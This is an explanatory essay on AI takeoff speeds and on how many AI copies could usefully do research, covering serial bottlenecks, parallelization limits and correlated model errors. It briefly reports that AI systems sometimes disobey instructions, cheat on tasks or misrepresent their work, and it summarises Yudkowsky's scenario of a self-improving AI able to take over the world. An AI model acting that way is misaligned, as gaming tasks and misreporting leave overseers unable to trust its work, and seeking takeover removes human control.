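# Will advanced AI bring rapid, parallel gains or slower, uneven ones?

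## The disagreement and the rates it is about

Forecasters disagree about how fast the world will change once artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do the work of human experts. Some expect companies to run huge numbers of these systems at once and do years of research in months. Others expect that slow experiments, tasks the systems do badly, scarce computing power and slow-changing institutions will make the effects uneven and spread them over decades.

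### Two pictures of advanced AI

The best-known account of rapid, parallel gains is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei avoids the usual term "artificial general intelligence" and instead defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use everything available to a person working from home (text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet), with more skill than the most capable people. It can work on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

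The definition also says that the computing resources used to train the model can then run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. These instances can work on unrelated tasks or work together as human colleagues do. Amodei summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The speed figure is based on models in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. The figure of millions is based on the size Amodei expected computer clusters to reach by about 2027.

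In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei repeated the definition and wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, or considerably further. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. The 50 million figure is part of a thought experiment about national security, not an estimate of how many instances a datacentre could run. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reported that Amodei repeated a more concrete forecast in Davos the same month, that AI would be doing what software engineers do within a year and that half of all white-collar jobs would be gone within five years.

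The slower picture takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, because new methods, the products firms build on them and the adoption of those products each move at their own pace. They reject scenarios of sudden takeoff and consider "superintelligence" incoherent as usually conceived. They offer their account as the median outcome, without putting probabilities on it.

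The two views overlap more than their names suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025. Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He guesses that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Both sides accept that obstacles outside AI will slow its effects, but they disagree about how much.

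### Four rates

Part of the trouble is the word "fast", which people apply to at least four different things.

AI capability is what the best systems can do. One measure of its growth is how long systems take to progress from tasks that occupy a person for an hour to tasks that occupy a person for a month. The pace of AI research is how quickly people and machines find better ways to build these systems. Research increases capability, but the two can grow at different rates. A company can also gain capability by buying more chips, and a laboratory can double its output of ideas while each idea adds less capability. Research outside AI, on drugs, batteries or particle physics, has its own pace, as do the economy and daily life, where change shows in what people earn, buy and do at work.

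A person can consistently expect one of these rates to be high and another low. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the researcher Tom Davidson describes a fast takeoff in AI capability with a slow takeoff in impact, because regulations, safety concerns and other obstacles keep the new systems out of the economy and ease only gradually, over many decades. He also allows for the reverse, where impact grows faster than capability because organisations adopt advanced systems with less delay than they adopted crude ones.

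People who study the subject do hold such mixed views. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argue that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Yet they also allow that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology by much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Amodei makes a milder version of this point in a footnote to his 2024 essay, where he says that AI will keep getting smarter quickly while factors other than intelligence come to limit what it achieves.

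The distinction matters most for interpreting evidence. A new model's excellent code is no sign that clinical trials will get shorter. Davidson points out that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist, so flat productivity statistics do not show that capability has stalled.

### Copies, steps and inputs

A copy is one running instance of a trained model. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies at once as its chips allow. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools, without a person directing each step. Unlike a chatbot that only answers a question about train times, an agent might compare routes, book the seats and rebook them if the train is cancelled.

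How much a large number of AI copies can achieve depends on the work. Ten people can address a thousand envelopes in about a tenth of the time one person needs, because this is parallel work, in which nobody has to wait for anybody else. A cake takes just as long to bake however many people help, and nobody can ice it until it has cooled. Icing the cake is a serial step, which means it cannot start until an earlier step is finished. Most research mixes parallel and serial work, which is why forecasters who agree on the number of copies can still disagree about the gain.

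Economists call two inputs to production substitutes if one can do the other's job, as margarine can replace butter in most baking. They call them complements if each is more useful when the other is available. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots when it has run out of planes. The dispute about AI is largely about whether thinking is a substitute for or a complement to other inputs, such as laboratories, chips, factories and patients willing to join a trial.

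Most pairs of inputs are neither perfect substitutes nor perfect complements, so economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure where a pair lies between these extremes. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs that buyers use changes when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 per cent. The elasticity is high for butter and margarine, and close to zero for bicycle frames and wheels, because a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels whatever they cost. If the elasticity is above 1, an input that becomes much cheaper takes a growing share of total spending. If it is below 1, spending shifts towards the input that has stayed scarce, and adding more of the cheap one brings smaller and smaller gains.

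In Davidson's growth model, if technology and the stock of physical capital (machines, buildings, equipment) stay fixed while the supply of thinking grows without limit, world output rises only about fourfold. This is because more thinking can't replace the physical inputs needed to build, for example, a house. A fourfold rise would still be enormous by historical standards, and the limit rises as soon as technology improves or people build more capital. But in the model, going from 100 billion human-level AI systems to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two.

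A bottleneck is an input or step whose scarcity limits the whole in this way. When a full theatre empties through one narrow door, people leave faster if the door is widened, but not if the aisles are. Once the door is wide enough, the stairs become the bottleneck. Much of the disagreement between the fast and slow pictures is about how many bottlenecks there are and how quickly a very capable AI could ease them or find ways around them.

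### Where the argument comes from

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for explosive progress in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded, in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

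This argument doesn't specify a rate of progress. Better designs might come every week or every decade, and each might be a smaller improvement than the last. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. The argument is also mainly about capability, and it leaves open how long a new design would take to get built.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about how quickly AI would advance. The posts came out as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which uses "foom" for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly. Haggstrom (2013) summarises Yudkowsky's scenario. People create an AI that is better than they are at constructing AIs, it soon creates a smarter one, and the process repeats until, within perhaps weeks or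 even hours, it produces a system able to take over the world.

Hanson replied with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks investors for money. UberTool plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the set further, and keep the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson granted that tools help to improve one another, but argued that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

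The closest real case Hanson knew was the team around Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build ever better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed the public its first computer mouse, together with hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's group, unlike human brains, had too little cumulative advantage and turned its output back into input too slowly to take over the world.

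Hanson's objection is strong against a small team with a secret but weaker against a company that can run millions of copies of an AI, because the copies might themselves be the large community of builders. They may not also be the community of users, though. If many of the small insights come from people trying a tool in their own work, the company still has to wait for those people.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), later took up Hanson's side, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In 2018 he proposed a definition that statisticians could in principle check. In the wording that AI Impacts reproduces, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first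 one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise over a complete eight-year interval before the first two-year one. He reasoned that cruder versions of a technology come first, and that cruder AI would already have changed the world a great deal by the time powerful AI arrived.

"Slow" is a misleading word for Christiano's slow takeoff, which involves growth about five times as fast as the world is used to, with faster growth to follow. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. The latest doubling in Davidson's historical table, which ended in 2019, took 19 years, or less than 4 per cent a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, as AI Impacts notes, and "fast" for one that lasts minutes to days. The future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe might include no takeoff by Christiano's measure.

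The historical record somewhat favours Christiano's side of the debate. In Davidson's table, every doubling of world output since the year 1100 took at least a third as long as the one before it, whereas a fast takeoff requires one that takes about a quarter as long or less. AI Impacts found one plausible earlier exception, around the agricultural revolution, but estimates of output that far back are rough. Davidson still thought it plausible, giving it a probability of more than 20 per cent, that AI would bring a doubling that took less than an eighth as long as the one before.

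### What AI systems already do

Good, Hanson and Yudkowsky were writing about machines that did not exist. By late 2026, AI systems had reached human level at many research tasks. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks lasting seconds. Staff at leading AI companies hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some hand over all their coding. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80 per cent of approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. AI systems have also found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. But they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent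 their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

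## How many copies of a model could run at once

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that costs almost nothing to copy. A second surgeon, by contrast, takes as long to train as the first. The supply of chips limits how many copies can run, but the developer already has a great many chips because it needed them for training. A large training run can last three months or more and process trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each equal to about three-quarters of an English word on average. One copy doing a day's work processes a tiny fraction of that, so the chips that trained the model can afterwards run a very large number of copies.

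### From tokens to researchers

The usual way to put a number on this is a single division:

researcher equivalents = tokens the developer can generate per day ÷ tokens that one researcher-day of work takes

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, first estimates how many tokens OpenAI's chips could generate in a day. It draws on press reports to put OpenAI's stock of chips at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. About 44 per cent of these, or 480,000, ran finished models, and the rest did training and experiments. Chips running a model reach only a fraction of their top speed, which the paper takes to be 5 to 30 per cent, so these chips could do about 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion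 calculations per token, which implies roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other method starts from customer use. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and outside software that uses the model directly adds another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. The message length is an assumption, but the two methods give similar totals, and the combined estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

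The number of tokens that equals a day of human work is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens over eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would match the work of about 80 million people. But a token of human thought may not be worth the same as a token from GPT-5, so Epoch AI also used software tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had timed people on. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it does not mean that 7 million people could lose their jobs to OpenAI's chips.

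Some earlier estimates divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain. With the common guess of 10^15 calculations a second for the brain, OpenAI's chips would equal about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger.

Chan and colleagues applied the token method to AI research. They assumed that OpenAI's capacity was about 10 trillion tokens a day. To estimate the tokens in a researcher's day of work, they used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily capacity by that average gives 20 million researcher equivalents. They allowed for the tokens per researcher-day being about ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Even 2 million is far more than the thousands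 of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

### How many tokens does a day of research take?

The 500,000 figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from RE-Bench, which dates from 2024, and measures how much the models wrote in the time allowed, not how much they would have to write to match a day's work by a top researcher. Newer tests don't settle the matter, because most benchmarks of AI research have no human results to compare with, or only results at 8 or 40 hours. METR (2026) adds that the benchmark problems often differ from the work done at leading companies. A months-long research project may also need far more checking, rereading and starting again than a series of one-day exercises.

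Chan and colleagues also explicitly assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems, which could easily be wrong. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) report in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models. If the first system that can replace a senior researcher is larger, or has to reason for much longer, fewer copies of it will be able to run at once.

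If a researcher-day took 100 million tokens, a figure chosen for illustration, the same 10 trillion tokens a day would support 100,000 researcher equivalents, 200 times fewer than before. The table shows how much the result depends on this input. The costs use Epoch AI's assumed price for GPT-5 of $10 per million tokens written.

| Tokens per day of human work | Where the figure comes from | Workers from 10 trillion tokens a day | Cost per day of work |
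|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 42 million | $2.40 |
| 500,000 | RE-Bench runs | 20 million | $5 |
| 800,000 to 8 million | GPT-5 on timed software tasks | 1.3 to 12.5 million | $8 to $80 |
| 100 million | Illustration | 100,000 | $1,000 |

A workforce of 100,000 would still be large. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI companies had around 10,000 staff in total, not all of them researchers. The illustration also uses OpenAI's approximate 2025 capacity, and the company has added a lot of computing power since then.

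The costs in the last column can be compared with what researchers actually use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, meaning what an outside customer would pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median at $2,400. Emberson fitted a trend to this spending in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* and found that it was doubling about once a month.

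At $10 per million tokens, $2,400 would buy 240 million tokens. OpenAI's figure is the amount of AI used per human researcher, rather than the amount needed to do one researcher's work, so dividing by it would not give a reliable count of researcher equivalents (the result would be about 42,000). The two amounts could differ a great deal in either direction. A researcher may have several agents running at once, and in August OpenAI's research staff as a whole used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of one agent running) for every day of human work. Some of what those agents produce would have taken a person weeks, and some of it is discarded immediately.

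Converting dollars to tokens also has problems. Customers pay for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent working on a large body of code reads far more than it writes. The list price also differs from what the tokens cost OpenAI. And OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

Still, the gap between $5 and $2,400 means that people with easy access to these systems find uses for hundreds of times more AI than one worker would use by the RE-Bench figure. Some of that gap comes from people handing over more work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the tokens needed for each task are very unlikely to have grown that much. But if even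 a modest part of the growth comes from agents thinking longer about each problem, 500,000 tokens is too low for current systems.

### Who gets the chips

All these calculations count a company's whole capacity for running models as available for research, but most of the 19 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's estimate were answers to customers. If customers kept nine-tenths of the capacity, the 20 million researcher equivalents would fall to 2 million, and the 100,000 in the illustration would fall to 10,000. That last number is about the size of the companies' existing staff, so the case for a vast research workforce depends on how many tokens each task takes and how much business a company would give up.

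A company could free chips for automated research by turning away customers, if it thought the research was worth more than their fees. It could also take chips from training and experiments, but the new researchers would then have less computing power for testing their ideas. Either way, the chips have other uses, and OpenAI gave a small example in September. In August it had restricted research on its newest type of model, Astra, for security reasons, and the computing power for one kind of training on Astra fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. Outsiders can rarely see how companies divide their chips, which is one reason Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes computing power among the three things it proposes to report.

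Counting what customers pay for, instead of what the chips could do, gives a much lower estimate. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post, estimates 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world, fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. One of its three methods calculates how many workers the industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year could pay for. The post's standard worker writes 57.6 million tokens a month, or nearly 3 million per working day. That is well within Epoch AI's range, so the two estimates differ mainly in how many tokens they treat as available.

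More copies can also run at once as running costs fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a fall by a factor of more than 10 between April 2023 and March 2025. The study behind that summary, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

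If the price of using a model fell tenfold in a year, the same chips could probably run less than ten times as many copies, so 100,000 researcher equivalents would grow to fewer than a million. Gundlach and colleagues trace falling prices to economic forces such as competition, to better hardware and to better algorithms. A company can't run more copies by cutting its profit margin, and better hardware helps only once the company has bought it. Better algorithms do let existing chips run more copies, and if the copies discover those algorithms themselves, they could help increase their own number.

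These price falls are also for a fixed level of ability, and companies keep spending the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. So a developer might run ten times as many copies of last year's model without being able to run more copies of its best one.

### More copies, faster copies, better copies

A researcher equivalent is an amount of work, so one copy of a model can count as several. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second, day and night, produces about 8.6 million tokens a day. If a person's day of research takes 500,000 tokens, that copy works at about 17 times human speed, and the 20 million researcher equivalents are about 1.2 million copies. Counted the same way, Amodei's "country of geniuses" amounts to at least tens of millions of human equivalents.

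At 100 million tokens per researcher-day, the same copy would need nearly 12 days to do what a person does in one. The developer's 1.2 million copies would still do the work of 100,000 people together. A high token count therefore reduces the amount of research and also slows it, unless the developer finds a way to generate tokens faster or to split each task among several copies.

A company can choose, within limits, between running more copies of a model and running each copy faster. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from its memory to write each token. Copies served together share each fetch, so serving more of them at once produces more tokens in total, but each copy gets its tokens more slowly. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out this tradeoff. Epoch AI also notes that when a model works with very long documents, memory often limits the chips more than arithmetic does, so they generate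 fewer tokens than their arithmetic speed would suggest.

The company can also run fewer copies and use the computing power to get better answers, by letting each copy reason for longer or by having it try a problem ten times and keep the best attempt. Ten attempts at one problem use the tokens that could have gone to ten problems. This is worthwhile if the problem is important and a good answer is easy to recognise, but not if the model lacks a skill the problem needs. In 2025 Epoch AI pointed out that people could do many tasks that AI systems could not do with any amount of computing power, and running more copies of such a system on those tasks would only produce more failed attempts.

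More copies help with parallel research work, such as checking ten thousand computer programs for the same error. Faster copies help with that too, but they also help with serial work, such as a long proof. One worker at 17 times normal speed can do anything that 17 normal workers can do by taking their tasks in turn, but 17 workers may be no quicker than one at a chain of serial steps. So a million fast copies are more useful than many millions of slow ones doing the same total amount of work, even ignoring any problems the copies might have cooperating. Speed helps less when the next step is an experiment that takes a month, because a faster copy spends more of its time waiting.

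Better copies can have ideas that the existing copies would never have had. Chan and colleagues allow that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. In their model of AI progress, however, they treat a gain in ability as equivalent to a proportional gain in the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". If mediocre researchers can't replace a genius, this assumption understates what better models would add, and 20 million copies of a merely competent model might add much less to research than their number suggests.

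## Limits on dividing research among many workers

Doubling a laboratory's staff and equipment may not double its useful discoveries. A bakery that doubles its ovens, bakers and flour can bake twice as many loaves, because the new half can do exactly what the old half does. But if the new half of a laboratory repeats the old half's work, it makes the same discoveries, which adds little value. Economists call ideas nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time.

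The economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can split the research into different useful tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results. So the value of 20 million researcher equivalents depends on how well the research can be divided, as well as on how many AI copies a company can run.

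### Serial steps and Amdahl's law

Even if nobody duplicates anything, serial steps limit what a large team can gain. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the limit. If a fraction f of a job can go S times as fast and the rest can't speed up at all, then for the whole job

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose that 5 per cent of a project consists of serial steps and that 10,000 workers share the other 95 per cent perfectly. The shared work then takes about 0.01 per cent of the project's original time, but the serial steps still take 5 per cent, so the project finishes just under 20 times faster. A hundred workers would already have made it nearly 17 times faster, so the other 9,900 add very little. If f is the fraction of the work that can be shared, the speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f), which here is 20, however many workers join.

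Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same formula to science. If AI did 40 per cent of the work 90 times as fast, science as a whole would go only about 1.65 times as fast. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic, partly because it treats the bottlenecks as fixed. People often redesign a job so that fewer steps have to wait.

The ceiling on the speedup also rises if each copy thinks faster. If half of the serial 5 per cent in the first example is thinking and the other half is waiting for tests, copies that think 17 times as fast as a person raise the ceiling from 20 times to about 38.

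### The stepping-on-toes effect

Economists usually start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, which has no such ceiling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation as

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent β stands for the fishing-out effect, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, stands for the stepping-on-toes effect, the loss from duplication and coordination when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5.

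*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 0.75, at which a hundred times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast. Nobody has measured λ well, because when progress per researcher falls, the cause may be either crowding or harder problems (the fishing-out effect). The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1 in the best-known estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), their data do not show that λ is even well above zero.

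Human data may also exaggerate how much efficiency AI research would lose by being divided among many workers. A fast-growing field has to hire less able people and pay higher salaries, and both can look like crowding in the statistics. Copies of one model all have the same ability, however many there are.

For any λ above zero, the equation goes wrong when the number of researchers is very large, because it implies that enough of them can make progress arbitrarily fast. The table compares it with Amdahl's law, assuming that extra researchers can't shorten 5 per cent of the time research takes now.

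| Researchers, compared with now | Speed of progress, Jones's model (λ = 0.75) | Speed of progress, Amdahl's law (5% serial) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 times | 32 times | 17 times |
| 2,000 times | 300 times | 19.8 times |
| 2 million times | 53,000 times | 20 times |

In Jones's model, a 2,000-fold increase in researchers, from 10,000 humans to the equivalent of 20 million, would produce a year of progress every 29 hours. With a 2-million-fold increase, a year's progress would take ten minutes. Trammell gives the counterexample of a factory that makes robots. He argues that its productivity would not double in ten minutes however many of today's engineers joined it, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

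The two formulas give similar answers for small increases in the number of researchers. Human research staffs have grown gradually, so the historical record is a poor guide to which formula would be closer after a sudden, large increase in AI copies. As a compromise, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests assuming that AI researchers would take the most easily divided tasks first, so each additional one would help less.

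### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell's solution is to add another input to the model, which he calls parallelization technology and describes more fully in his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. It covers whatever helps people divide research, carry it out side by side, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would count, because it would let engineers test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate several AI agents on one project.

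Research then depends on whichever is scarcer:

effective research = the smaller of (raw research effort, the effort that current parallelization technology can use)

Suppose a company's tools can keep at most 50,000 researchers usefully busy (an invented number). Running 20 million AI copies would then produce no more research than running 50,000, until the tools improved. Trammell thinks tools have usually improved quickly enough for researchers to be the scarcer input. If he is right, past data can't show where the limit is, because research has rarely reached it.

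What happens after AI takes over AI research depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models are correct, and any intelligence explosion they predict happens. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, a slower explosion still happens. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress keep accelerating. For example, AI might then improve tenfold every four months instead of every year, and continue at that pace.

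This weakens a common argument for expecting an explosion, which is that the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than the research effort put into them. In Trammell's model, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would still be ruled out if quality grew more slowly than effort, but faster growth in quality no longer proves that one will happen.

The sharp ceiling is a simplification. The 50,001st researcher would probably add slightly less than the 50,000th, rather than nothing. A bigger weakness is that nobody knows how high the ceiling is. If AI research could already use 100 million copies productively, the limit would make no difference for some time. Trammell himself says the constraint may not delay an explosion at all and researchers have barely studied its size.

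### Where the limit comes from

One limit comes from what Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. Training a model involves some calculations that can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only something like faster chips can shorten each one.

Trammell shows that a company can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once and keeping the best, however many chips it has. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion numbers could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross the equipment needed just to store them. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better once they know the last result.

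Serial work also causes problems for teams that do no experiments. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 setups, giving both the same total computing power. On financial analysis, which divides easily, the best team arrangement did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. The teams had to use part of their fixed computing power for messages, so the result shows that extra agents can be a poor use of chips, but not that they would hurt a company with chips to spare.

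The other source of Trammell's limit is coordination. Researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results, move towards promising ideas and fit the pieces together. In software engineering, adding people to a project can slow it down for this reason, a problem known as the "mythical man-month". Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, note that n agents can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs, while a million make about 500 billion. Real teams avoid most of these links by giving agents fixed roles and passing messages through a coordinator, but the coordinator can then become a bottleneck.

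Researchers also need time to read each other's work. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which researchers either make discoveries or catch up with other people's. In the model, they have to spend more of their time catching up as the community grows.

Much of this should be easier for AI copies than for people. Trammell points out that new copies can start with identical knowledge, including the details of the current project, without years of education, and can share code, experiment logs and results. They also won't leave to found a competitor. He expects that replacing people with machines will cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

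Sharing everything with everyone would still be impossible, so someone would have to decide who needs to know what. If a million copies each wrote a 1,000-token report every day, a copy that read all the others' reports would have to read about a billion tokens a day, more than 100 times as many as it could write at 100 tokens a second.

### Identical blind spots

Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, which makes them easy to coordinate but also gives them the same weaknesses. Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

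*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean their errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which makes the exact figures less certain.

A standard formula in statistics shows how costly this is. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as the average of this many independent forecasters:

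n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.78, a thousand forecasters give about as much information as 1.3 independent ones, and a million give about the same. Copies of a single model might well be more alike than models from three companies.

This calculation applies to averaging opinions and is too pessimistic for research where a test can identify a good answer, because then only one copy has to find it. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports that separate runs of one model, started from the same point, got stuck for long stretches at very different levels of success. Each run kept refining its own small group of related ideas, which the paper calls an "idea basin". A company that ran a hundred copies and kept the best result would therefore often beat one that ran a single copy.

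Separate runs sometimes all arrive at the same solution. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents had to find a way for a model to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. More than 20 runs produced the same basic recipe under different names, and another would probably have done the same.

Letting agents talk to one another can prevent duplicated work, but it can also reduce the number of ideas that anyone tries. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss and write research proposals. When the groups grew from three agents to seven, a measure of the number of distinct ideas in their proposals rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups in which more of the agents talked to one another settled on an idea sooner.

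Trammell accepts that copies of today's AI models are much less varied than people, and calls this a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects the problem to shrink eventually, because developers can change a neural network far more than anyone can change a brain, and could deliberately train copies to think differently.

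### Measuring the limit

Trammell proposes an experiment to find out how much these problems matter. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making training more efficient in NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. They would measure how far each group got in a fixed time and find the size at which extra agents mostly repeated work or got in each other's way. Then they would improve the coordination tools and see how much that size changed. It would be hard to separate crowding from the fishing-out effect, since a group that gets further also reaches harder problems.

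He also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If each one works without the others, different people could have found them at the same time. If most of them help only when combined with earlier ones, they probably had to be found in order.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a small-scale experiment similar to Trammell's. Agents tried to improve a small language model within strict limits on its size and training time. The paper compares one agent with ten identical agents and with ten specialists, each responsible for a different part of the problem. It also tests specialists that couldn't see the shared log of earlier trials. Each setup had 200 trials.

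| Setup | Trials per hour | Distinct ideas (estimated from wording) | Successful improvements | Fall in the model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2.3 | 62 | 14 | 0.52% |
| Ten identical agents | 16.8 | 41 | 10 | 0.60% |
| Ten specialists | 18.2 | 135 | 16 | 0.73% |
| Ten specialists, no shared log | not given | 122 | 3 | 0.33% |

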